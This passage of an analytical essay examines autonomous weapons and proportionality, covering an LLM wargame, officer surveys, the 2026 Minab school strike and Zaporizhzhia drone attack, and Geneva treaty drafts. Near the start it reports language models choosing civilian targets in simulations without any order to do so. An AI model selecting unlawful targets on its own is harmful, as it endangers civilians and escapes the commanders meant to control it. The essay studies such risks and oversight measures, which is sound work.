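A simulation allows up to 252 actions (six countries taking three actions on each of 14 turns), so even LLaMA aimed at civilians in only about 1.4 percent of the actions open to it, but that is far too often for a rule that should never fail. Nobody had ordered the models to attack civilians. Drinkall cites other researchers who gave models openly unlawful orders and checked whether they refused, but a model could pass that test and still choose an unlawful target by itself.

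A designer could prevent these strikes by removing civilian targets from the list of options, as the first filter in the Amsterdam design does. The models could still choose dual-use strikes, which require a judgment about proportionality and which all three models chose about equally often. Every model's average casualty score also rose during the simulations, which a test with only one decision per model would not have revealed.

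Drinkall concludes that an army choosing a model is also choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. The evidence is clearest for the two models at the extremes, LLaMA and Gemini, which were the only pair with a statistically significant difference in the number of civilian strikes. The region made little difference.

The simulations don't show how the models weighed harm against advantage, because no target had a score for advantage. The casualty score also puts a hospital and a bridge on one scale, although the law forbids any attack on a working hospital. Drinkall acknowledges that offering so many strike options may have encouraged violence. No human players took part for comparison. All three models are now old, so the figures shouldn't be applied to current ones, but the same test could be run on any model an army is considering.

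### What a program would learn from the answers

Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan told the Israel Democracy Institute that he and his colleagues had hoped experts would help them find the coefficient that converts military value into permitted deaths, but the experts couldn't. "Nobody can actually say what this number should be," he said.

A government could pick a number anyway, but it would be imposing one view. Suppose it set the limit for an enemy headquarters at 50 deaths, the officers' median, and a strike would probably kill 45. At least a quarter of the officers who gave a number would refuse the strike, because they would accept no more than 30. At least another quarter would accept more than four times as many deaths.

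If a program is trained on everyone's answers, its predictions may be pulled towards the average, because many programs learn by minimising the square of their errors. The officers' average answer for the headquarters was 11,448 deaths, more than 200 times the median. One extreme answer probably explains most of that average, since the published average and standard deviation are about what one would expect if one of the 99 officers had answered one million.

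The average answer for the air base was 30,888, and the figures are consistent with a single answer of about three million having raised it. A program trained on the averages would therefore permit nearly three times as many deaths for a small air base as for the enemy's main headquarters. If it were trained on the medians instead, it would permit 50 for both. But when the researchers compared each officer's two answers, they found that officers on average accepted more deaths for the headquarters. This was the only point on which the officers' judgments followed the law, and neither training method would preserve it.

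Programmers could discard extreme answers, or train the software on how each officer ranked the two attacks. Someone would then have to decide whether an officer who wrote "one million" had made a mistake or meant that almost any number was acceptable, and whether to include answers from Israelis, Americans or both. None of these decisions would be visible in the weapon's final limit.

A program could estimate what share of officers would accept an attack, rather than average their answers, and let the weapon proceed only if, say, 95 percent would. This threshold would also be a policy choice, but people could understand and debate it more easily than a coefficient.

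### Whether agreement on extreme cases is enough

Statman and colleagues don't conclude that armies should abandon proportionality. Two of them, Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, point out that experts do agree when the harm is very small or very large compared with the gain. They suggest that the treaty's drafters may have had only these extreme cases in mind when they prohibited "excessive" harm. This fits Gillard's view that the standard is wide but not indeterminate. If a weapon can hold fire in all the disputed cases, it doesn't need to judge whether the harm in them would be excessive.

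The answers give some idea of how low such a limit would have to be. In each group, at least three-quarters of those who gave a number would have accepted ten deaths for either target. A limit of ten would still be too high for those who allowed no civilian deaths, including a substantial share of the public. It would also block many attacks that officers considered proportionate, since at least half of the officers who gave a number would accept 50 deaths for either target.

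Such a limit would apply only to targets of similar value. Participants in the experiment did not judge strikes on less valuable targets, such as a supply truck or an air-defence vehicle that had fired its last missile. Ten deaths might be clearly acceptable in a strike on a headquarters but clearly excessive in a strike on an empty launcher.

Some scholars would stop looking for a number. Amichai Cohen, a law professor who also replied in the Hebrew report, thinks the rule protects civilians mainly by requiring care. He would ask whether a commander gathered the available information, planned the attack to reduce harm, gave a warning where possible, left the decision to the person who knew most, and investigated any civilian deaths afterwards. He says that in the few international convictions for breaking the rule, the attackers had also failed to take every precaution. *In Bello Proportionality*,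 a 2022 follow-up to the experiment, questions whether the rule can give practical guidance and turns to virtue ethics, which focuses on the character of the person who acts.

Both approaches suit a human commander better than a weapon. An army can follow Cohen's steps before launching an autonomous weapon and investigate afterwards. But if twelve people walk up to the target during the flight, the weapon must either continue or turn away, and it can't use a record of careful planning to decide between them.

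Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan consider a general policy of holding back in doubtful cases, but warn that restraint also has moral drawbacks, such as leaving an army's own civilians exposed to attack. They suggest that states might follow the policy unless their existence is at stake, in which case they would act on their best judgment. A government that programmed this exception into its weapons would need to decide who may declare that the state's existence is at stake, because that person could remove the restraint during a war.

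## Two strikes in 2026, on the Minab school and the Zaporizhzhia petrol station

Officers in a war often can't rely on the facts in front of them, as people in the experiments could. In February 2026 American forces destroyed a school in Minab, in southern Iran, that their database listed as part of a naval base. In July a Russian drone killed three people beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, and nothing reported about its software suggests that it took civilians into account.

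The Minab strike used AI-supported targeting but not an autonomous weapon, because the missiles flew to coordinates that people had chosen and approved. The Zaporizhzhia drone seems to have been autonomous. People sent it to the petrol station, but its software reportedly chose what to hit there.

### A school listed as a naval base

On 28 February, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school during morning classes. Most of the pupils were girls aged 7 to 12. Just Security's legal analysis, *When Intelligence Fails* (2026), counts three missiles, the second of which hit the prayer room where the principal had reportedly gathered the children. A later Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), counts two.

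The building had once belonged to a base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy. Between 2013 and 2016 the Iranians fenced it off, took down the watchtowers, opened three public entrances and painted a sports field on the asphalt. These changes were visible in commercial satellite images. But The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March, from the military's preliminary findings, that the US Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the building as military and that officers at Central Command used the agency's data to set the coordinates.

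In 2019 an American analyst recorded the change in a system that had no connection to the main targeting database. Someone reviewed the building again in later years but still didn't update the main record, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* (2026).

The databases also contained warnings that some records on Iran were out of date and needed review. Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, says that senior commanders bypassed these warnings and approved strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war. American officials neither confirmed nor denied this, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. The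 warnings concerned the age of the records, so a commander could have ignored them without knowing that the building was a school.

The law requires attackers to presume that a school is civilian when in doubt, but the database had the opposite default, keeping the military label until somebody removed it. The American no-strike rules require officers to record when an enemy unit moves into a school, but when a school moves into a former barracks, the list does not protect it until somebody notices the change.

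### What Maven did

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines more than 150 sources of data and helps officers choose targets and weapons. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, calls it a decision-support program. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision at Minab, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). His opinion is not a finding of the Pentagon's inquiry, but it fits what the officials describe.

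Those officials, who were involved in the inquiry, told Bloomberg that the school was entered into Maven under its old classification and that Maven then listed it among the recommended targets for the first day. In earlier conflicts, staff had spent hours preparing target lists. Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes, and the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

Some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company may well be right that the software worked as designed, in which case those people would have been relying on a check it didn't have. After the strike, Palantir added a check that re-examines the intelligence behind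 a target for anything that would disqualify it. A person familiar with the work said the check had already caught some anomalies.

A human check was also missing, because nobody from Central Command's civilian-harm team reviewed the site. Cuts under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had reduced the team from ten people to one. Such reviews had become routine but were not compulsory, and nobody knows whether one would have caught the mistake.

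### The death counts and the unpublished inquiry

Reported death tolls differ. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gives figures from the UN's fact-finding mission and Minab's prosecutor, while Human Rights Watch (2026) cites an early figure from the Iranian authorities.

| Who counted | Dead | Children among them | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | 123 | Shalev |
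| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 | Shalev |
| Amnesty International | 156 | 120 | Straight Arrow News |
| Bloomberg | More than 150 | At least 123 | Los Angeles Times |
| Iranian authorities, by 12 March | At least 175 | No figure | Human Rights Watch |
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 | Cohen |

The UN's figure is probably the best, since its investigators made their own count and came within one of the prosecutor's. The highest figure, 168, may come from confusing the total killed with the number of children killed. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) gives it as Iran's total for everyone killed, while CNN gives it as the number of children.

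The Pentagon has published nothing about the causes. Its inquiry began in March, and the officer in charge reportedly submitted a first version in April, which Central Command has kept. By early July the military had not ordered the usual final review, in which intelligence analysts examine everything known about a strike. One American official told CNN that the inquiry was meant to replace that review. *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) cites an October Bloomberg story that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the report would not be published until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The Pentagon had still not released it by 26 November, when O'Connor (2026) reviewed the case for Newsweek in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. The account of the warnings and Maven therefore depends on anonymous officials, though several outlets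 found sources who broadly agree.

The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It said the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". Anzalone (2026) reports in *UN Report* that the mission also rejected the possibility that the school was hit by accident during an attack on the base next door. That fits the leaked account, in which the missiles hit the building on the target list. Just Security, working from the preliminary findings, considered a prosecution for intentionally attacking civilians unlikely, because nobody in the chain seemed to have known that the building was a school. But it regarded the failure to check as a breach of the law in itself.

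### Why a stricter limit would not have saved the school

A planner who believed the building was an unoccupied military facility could have expected almost no civilian deaths. Just Security points out that this estimate would satisfy the rule of proportionality on its face. If planners expected no deaths, no casualty limit or value of *p* in the Amsterdam formula could have stopped the attack. The estimate for the 2017 Mosul strike was too low in the same way.

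Arkin's governor would have done no better if it had relied on the same record. Its certainty test checks whether the weapon has found its target. The missiles hit the building they were aimed at, but the mistake was about what that building was used for.

MinAI might have helped, because it covers schools. But if its list of schools came from the same database, it would have had to recognise this one by sight. In a discouraging recent test, Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, gave several of them satellite photographs from 2024 and 2025, in which a wall separates the school from the base, and asked them to mark military targets. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69 percent of trials, more often than any other model. Vals had asked general-purpose models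 to find targets, so software trained to find schools might do much better. The test also doesn't show what software did in February, but it does show that a program can mistake a school for a military target even in a recent photograph.

An expiry date on the military label looks more promising. If nobody had confirmed a label for a year, the system would block the attack until an analyst looked at a recent image. Commanders could ignore the warnings in the American databases, which contained much the same information, but a block would have forced somebody to look. It would also have delayed lawful attacks, though perhaps not by much. To take invented figures, if 300 of the first day's targets had expired labels and each took half an hour to check, 19 analysts could finish in one eight-hour shift. The result of each check would have to go into the database that planners use, which is the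 step where the 2019 note failed.

An autonomous weapon loaded with the old record would presumably have attacked the school too. It is less clear whether it would have been more likely to do so than humans were, since analysts, lawyers and commanders all had a chance to stop the strike and none of them did.

### The drone at the petrol station

*A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) is a New York Times investigation of the Zaporizhzhia attack. On 6 July a Molniya, a small Russian drone that looks like a model aeroplane, dived towards a petrol station, hit a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksiy Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpiy, 48. Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* gives their names and ages.

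Ukrainian officers and drone experts told Kramer that Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to that station. Once it was close, its software chose the exact target, most likely propane tanks. Investigators found a Jetson Orin, a small computer made by the American company Nvidia that costs a few hundred dollars. Its unencrypted contents reportedly included terrain images for navigation and code that showed which kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack.

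Outsiders have only the Ukrainian side's account of the drone that killed three people and of the code. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the wreckage officials showed to reporters came from two other drones, which had not exploded. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that those two contained a Jetson Orin.

The drones had no antennas, and the group of about six that attacked on 6 July sent no radio signals, which is good evidence that nobody was steering them. It doesn't prove that they chose their own targets. *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, in Rzeczpospolita, points out that a drone can also fly to fixed coordinates without a radio. The case that they chose their own targets depends mainly on the code. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said this would be the first documented case of such a Russian drone killing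 civilians.

### How a target profile works

Someone who lays a mine also sets a target profile, in that case a certain pressure on the ground. A drone with a camera needs a more complicated profile. Developers show a program thousands of images until it can tell, for example, a propane tank from other objects, without writing a definition of a tank. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert in Kharkiv, told Kramer that this drone had been trained in virtual reality. During an attack, such software typically scores how well each object in view matches the profile and steers the drone towards one with a high enough score.

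People in Zaporizhzhia therefore picked the station, the kinds of object and presumably the score required, while the software picked one object. In earlier drones, an operator selected the target on a screen and the software only kept the drone pointed at it, so the operator could at least see who was standing nearby.

A score for resemblance contains no information about those people. If the software gives a score of 95 percent for a propane tank, it gives the same score when 20 people are queueing beside the tank. To estimate the harm, the software would have to detect the people, including any behind a wall or inside the shop, and determine whether they were civilians. It would also have to predict how far the blast and fragments would reach, and whether the propane would explode.

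A program that estimates expected deaths would also have to account for misses. Suppose hitting a tank would hurt no bystanders, but the drone has a 30 percent chance of crashing beside a building and killing three people. Expected deaths are 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, but a program that assumed a direct hit would estimate zero. The drone in Zaporizhzhia did miss, and its crash killed people who may have been far from its intended target. Nobody has shown that the software mistook a person for a tank, and a drone with a pilot can also crash into a wall.

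The profile also can't establish that a tank is a lawful target. A propane tank at an ordinary petrol station is normally a civilian object, and one that supplies an army can look the same. Local officials said that Russia had been testing these drones on pumps and propane tanks as well as on military recruitment centres. If the officials are right, the software may have picked out the kind of object its developers intended, and people may have made the unlawful decision before launch.

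### A wrong record and a missing test

The law protected the school at Minab, and American procedures had a place to record that protection. Correcting one database entry would probably have kept the school off the target list. No such correction is known to have been available at Zaporizhzhia. Newer terrain images might have helped the drone avoid the wall, but they would not have made it turn away from people. The drone's code may have included a test for civilians that Ukrainian officials didn't mention, but if so, the test failed to prevent this attack.

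Several of the proposed designs could have prevented the drone strike. Zając would allow autonomous weapons to search only for military hardware, which excludes propane tanks. The Amsterdam group's first filter would remove a petrol station before any scoring if somebody had recorded it as civilian. A casualty limit of zero might have turned the drone away if its camera had detected anyone in time. MinAI would probably have let the drone continue, since a petrol station displays no protected emblem. The drone had no antenna, so a commander could not have sent it a new limit after launch.

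Some experts argue that armies should one day be required to put AI in their weapons, because an artillery shell can't detect what it is about to hit. The Zaporizhzhia drone had a camera and a computer, and developers can train a program to recognise people in the same way they train it to recognise tanks. But a program that recognises people can be used to attack them as easily as to spare them, so the benefit to civilians depends on what developers program it to do when it recognises a person.

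Larry Lewis, the former Pentagon adviser who wanted the military to compare predicted deaths with actual ones, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for their AI tools to include features that prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them. Palantir's new check came within months of the strike, which supports his claim and suggests that the main obstacle before February was not technical.

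## Rules on who may set and change a weapon's limits

Lewis says that armed forces rarely ask for features that protect civilians. Governments could agree to require such features, and the closest they have come is the text that the expert group in Geneva adopted in September 2026. It calls for people to restrict what an autonomous weapon may do, but lets each state decide how tight the restrictions are.

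### The limits in the Geneva text

The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) revised its drafts for more than two years. Under its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), states should restrict "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements". The draft also states that a person should assess the legal obligations, and that users should be able to switch the weapon off in time, unless it can disable or destroy itself.

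The draft also said that after activation, a weapon's mission parameters "cannot significantly be modified by the system without human intervention", even if the weapon learns as it operates. A drone could not, for example, decide by itself to search a second village. But the word "significantly" would allow it to make small changes, and the draft doesn't define which changes count as small.

This provision restricts the weapon much more than its users. The draft would allow an officer to raise the casualty limit from three to 20 during the flight, because that would be human intervention. It doesn't treat loosening a limit differently from tightening one, nor does it require a second person to agree, which Arkin's two-key permission did require for prohibitions. It requires a responsible chain of command, but each army decides who in that chain may change what.

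The wording changed several times before September. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the group's last session, describes a version in which only a human could change the target and mission parameters. Shortly before adoption, according to a UN transcript, Türkiye recorded its understanding that paragraph 36(d) still allows autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a person has authorised. Navigation is fairly harmless, but a drone permitted to protect itself might attack something that nobody had in mind at launch.

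The chair also recorded that the group's definition depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or main function. A drone that can choose its own targets therefore meets the definition even if an army bought it mainly for pilots to steer.

The drafts put no numbers on their limits. In a debate transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the ICRC pointed out that the measures set no maximum area or time. It regarded them as a bare minimum for every autonomous weapon. Canada replied that they were not existing obligations and were not cumulative, and Bangladesh worried that phrases such as "can limit" would make safeguards optional. One state could confine a drone to a single street for ten minutes, another could let one operate across a province for a week, and both could say they had limited its area and duration. The second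 state would find it much harder to show that it could anticipate the drone's effects, which the drafts also required.

### What the group cut

Several provisions became weaker or disappeared in the final week:

| Subject | Earlier wording | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of people | "Human judgement and control" | Became "control and human judgement" | Israel thought the old phrase suggested continuous human control |
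| Applicable law | International law, in particular humanitarian law | Narrowed to the law of armed conflict | Israel feared that the phrase would import duties from other fields of law |
| Performance | References to predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable weapons | Removed | Some delegations said these were not agreed legal terms |
| Manufacture and transfer | States "shall refrain" from making or transferring weapons that can't comply with the law | Removed | "Shall" sounded like a treaty, and "should" might weaken existing duties |

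Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text. It adds that the final version lost its references to ethical considerations and to the design and development of weapons. The American delegate had described the remaining work as largely technical, because states belong to different treaties and the text has to avoid presenting unsettled law as settled. That is a fair concern about the word "must", but it doesn't explain why a non-binding text couldn't recommend that a weapon be predictable.

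The loss of predictability and traceability matters most for adjustable limits. An area limit doesn't protect civilians if the weapon doesn't reliably stay inside it. Britain described a traceable system as one whose data and decisions people can reconstruct afterwards, and for a weapon this would include a record of its settings and who had changed them. After the Zaporizhzhia strike, investigators could examine the code only because it was unencrypted.

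In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, the chair said the adopted text still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental.

### The Red Cross position

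The ICRC wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes that the ban on targeting people cover weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", a phrase close to the definition in the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The ban would also cover any weapon whose target profile represents a person.

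The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also expects the weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals.

For the remaining weapons, the working paper repeats the ICRC's demand that targets be limited to objects that are military by nature, because a tank's status is much less likely to change during a flight than the status of a bus briefly carrying soldiers. The December draft would have restricted the weapons to "military objects" inside "a defined perimeter", but the July draft dropped this restriction. The ICRC said this removal and the lack of any ban on targeting people significantly undermined the text.

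These rules would limit where armies may use autonomous weapons, so that software would not have to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. If an army sends the weapons only where there are no civilians, as the ICRC also wants, the expected civilian harm is close to zero.

Under these rules, nobody could send an autonomous weapon after the air-defence vehicle beside the block of flats, so it wouldn't matter that the software failed to detect the families returning. If the same vehicle stood in an empty desert and had fired all its missiles, the attack might waste a weapon but would endanger no civilians. The weapon could still kill crew members surrendering beside the vehicle with their hands up, because the ban on profiles that represent people wouldn't cover a profile of a vehicle. Only a supervisor who could call off the attack, or software that could detect surrender, would help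 them.

Armies would have to give up some lawful attacks, for example on a house that the enemy uses as a headquarters. They could still attack it with a weapon that a person aims, though jamming may make that difficult. People would also have to predict whether an area will stay empty. That prediction can be wrong too, but they can check it with a camera, unlike a score for military advantage.

In *The machines must not choose who dies*, a guest essay on the ICRC's blog, the Jesuit humanitarian worker Owuamanam (2026) supports the same ban for a different reason. Owuamanam argues that someone must hold each death in conscience at the moment it happens, and that talk of thresholds hides what people are deciding. On this view, even a perfectly accurate weapon with a casualty limit of zero would be wrong if it targeted soldiers. But the argument seems to rule out ordinary artillery too, since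 a crew firing at a map reference doesn't know whom it is killing. The ICRC's argument about the wounded and the surrendering doesn't have this problem.

### The case that existing law is enough

Al-Monitor (2026) reported in March that Russia and the United States, among others, oppose new binding rules because they consider existing law sufficient. At the September preparatory meeting, Russia said that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons with AI, that nobody had given a convincing reason for further restrictions, and that such weapons could reduce the harm of war. It accepted that people must keep control but wanted each state to choose how.

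Other states objected to particular rules. Singapore, for example, opposed a proposal that people should be able to act on their judgment throughout a weapon's operation. Its delegate said that nobody can usefully intervene in an air-defence system when missiles are seconds away. This is a good objection to a general rule of constant supervision, but it has less force against the ICRC's position. The ICRC told the group that the law requires control over a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but not necessarily direct control of the weapon.

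The general rules do have an advantage over a list of permitted targets, because they adapt to circumstances that treaty drafters can't foresee. If software eventually distinguished an enemy headquarters from a home better than people do, a ban on using it there could lead to civilian deaths.

But general rules are hard to enforce before an attack. Existing law didn't protect the people at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Russia could argue that the station supplied the army, and outsiders would need evidence about its customers to refute this. If the law allowed autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, a target profile for propane tanks would itself be a violation. An inspector could find it in the code before anyone launched the drone, but Russia would first have to accept the rule and allow the inspection.

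The November review conference didn't settle the disagreement. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had formally proposed negotiations. According to Human Rights Watch, 70 parties to the convention had supported negotiations by September, but the convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision.

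States agreed on two years for developing an instrument, and in that time the expert group will also recommend whether to make it a binding protocol. The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the path to a binding treaty was "still open", Anews reports. The ICRC called the result a missed opportunity, pointing to a General Assembly committee vote in October in which 163 states had called for negotiations on an instrument. States could negotiate a treaty outside the convention. No single country could veto it there, but it would bind only the states that joined.

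### Directive 3000.09, and the debate in Britain and NATO

Without a treaty, armies write most of these rules for themselves. The main American document is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last rewrote in January 2023. Outlook India (2026) still described it as the American framework shortly before the November conference. The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to choose each target.

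Under the directive, a weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must break off or get further instructions from the operator. Senior Pentagon officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding; exceptions include some defences against incoming missiles. The deputy defense secretary can waive this review for urgent military need.

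The directive is stricter than the Geneva drafts about who decides, because it names the offices that must approve a weapon. It is also easier to loosen, because the Pentagon can rewrite it, just as it dropped the casualty cut-off value in 2018. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported in June that the United States was pushing to use fully autonomous weapons, although a senior special operations officer urged troops to be careful. The directive already permits such weapons, so using them would not require changing it.

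British officials were considering lifting the requirement that people always choose the targets, according to Semafor, which cited the Financial Times. One official said that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Other NATO countries were having a similar debate.

The official's argument is legally weak, because an enemy's violations don't release an army from its own duties. The argument from jamming is better, because an army that insists on human selection of targets may be unable to attack with its drones when they are jammed. In Ukraine, drones increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts the link to their pilots. The British requirement is also a policy, stricter than the law as the ICRC describes it, so Britain could probably drop it without breaking the law. But then a person who now looks at each target, and perhaps notices a family beside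 it, would approve only a target profile, an area and a time.

The British position in Geneva is consistent with this change. Britain's delegate told the group that human mechanisms of control are only one part of the controls needed, and that human judgment in applying the law is the critical element. An officer can exercise that judgment hours before an attack, as Zając proposes for casualty limits.

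### When a changed weapon needs another review

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons, and few publish the results. The United States and Türkiye are not parties to the Protocol, though Pentagon policy requires legal reviews. Ukraine's delegate said that some states outside the Protocol have effective reviews, while some parties have none.

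The phrase "some or all circumstances" is useful for autonomous weapons because reviewers can approve a drone for use at sea and refuse it for towns. Moving the drone to a town then calls for another review, even if its software hasn't changed.

The December draft asked for a review whenever a modification had "a significant impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets, or on its anticipated effects. Britain preferred "material" to "significant", saying it was more familiar to legal reviewers, according to another United Nations transcript. On 3 September the chair adopted "material" throughout, finding terms like "substantially" too vague, according to that day's transcript. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had wanted no qualifier, to prevent permissive readings, but an army would then have to review every minor software repair and might put off repairs that made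 the weapon safer.

Changing a weapon's settings can matter as much as changing its code. Suppose reviewers approve a drone that attacks anything its software gives a score of at least 95 percent for being a tank. In tests, it mistakes two in every 1,000 civilian lorries for tanks. A commander then lowers the required score to 80 percent, and the drone mistakes 30 in every 1,000 (the figures are invented). The code is unchanged, but the drone makes fifteen times as many of these mistakes, a rate no reviewer has approved.

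Reviewers could avoid repeat reviews by approving a range of settings. They might test the drone at scores from 90 to 99 percent and let commanders choose any value in that range, so that only a lower score would need a new review. They could do the same for casualty limits. Commanders could always tighten a limit immediately, but could loosen it only within the range that reviewers had tested.

Software that learns after approval is harder to keep within a range, because no single setting shows what has changed. If ten updates each add three misidentified lorries per 1,000, none may seem material, but together they raise the rate from two per 1,000 to 32. Reviewers should compare each update with the version they approved, not with the previous update. Training can also improve one ability while weakening another. A drone that has learned to find camouflaged tanks may have become worse at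 recognising surrender, so testers need to repeat all the tests, not just those for tanks.

Directive 3000.09 covers some changes to approved weapons. A weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change substantially, and testers must evaluate it again if machine learning changes how it operates. The simplest precaution is to prevent a weapon from learning during a mission and to install learned changes only after a review.

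### Limits set by a supplier

A company that supplies the software can also try to fix a limit through its contract. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a public statement in February that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that the AI models of the time were not reliable enough to run them.

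Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans for either use, but that a supplier should not dictate what the military may lawfully do. When the talks failed, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company went to court.

Anthropic was well placed to judge how reliable its models were. The Pentagon had the better argument about who should decide in general, because voters can't remove a company's managers, and a supplier that can change its terms could disrupt a wartime operation. But the Pentagon's assurance that it had no such plans was a policy it could change without asking anyone outside the government. A contract also protects civilians less than a limit in the weapon's software, because a supplier that can't see how an army uses its model may never learn that the army has broken the terms.
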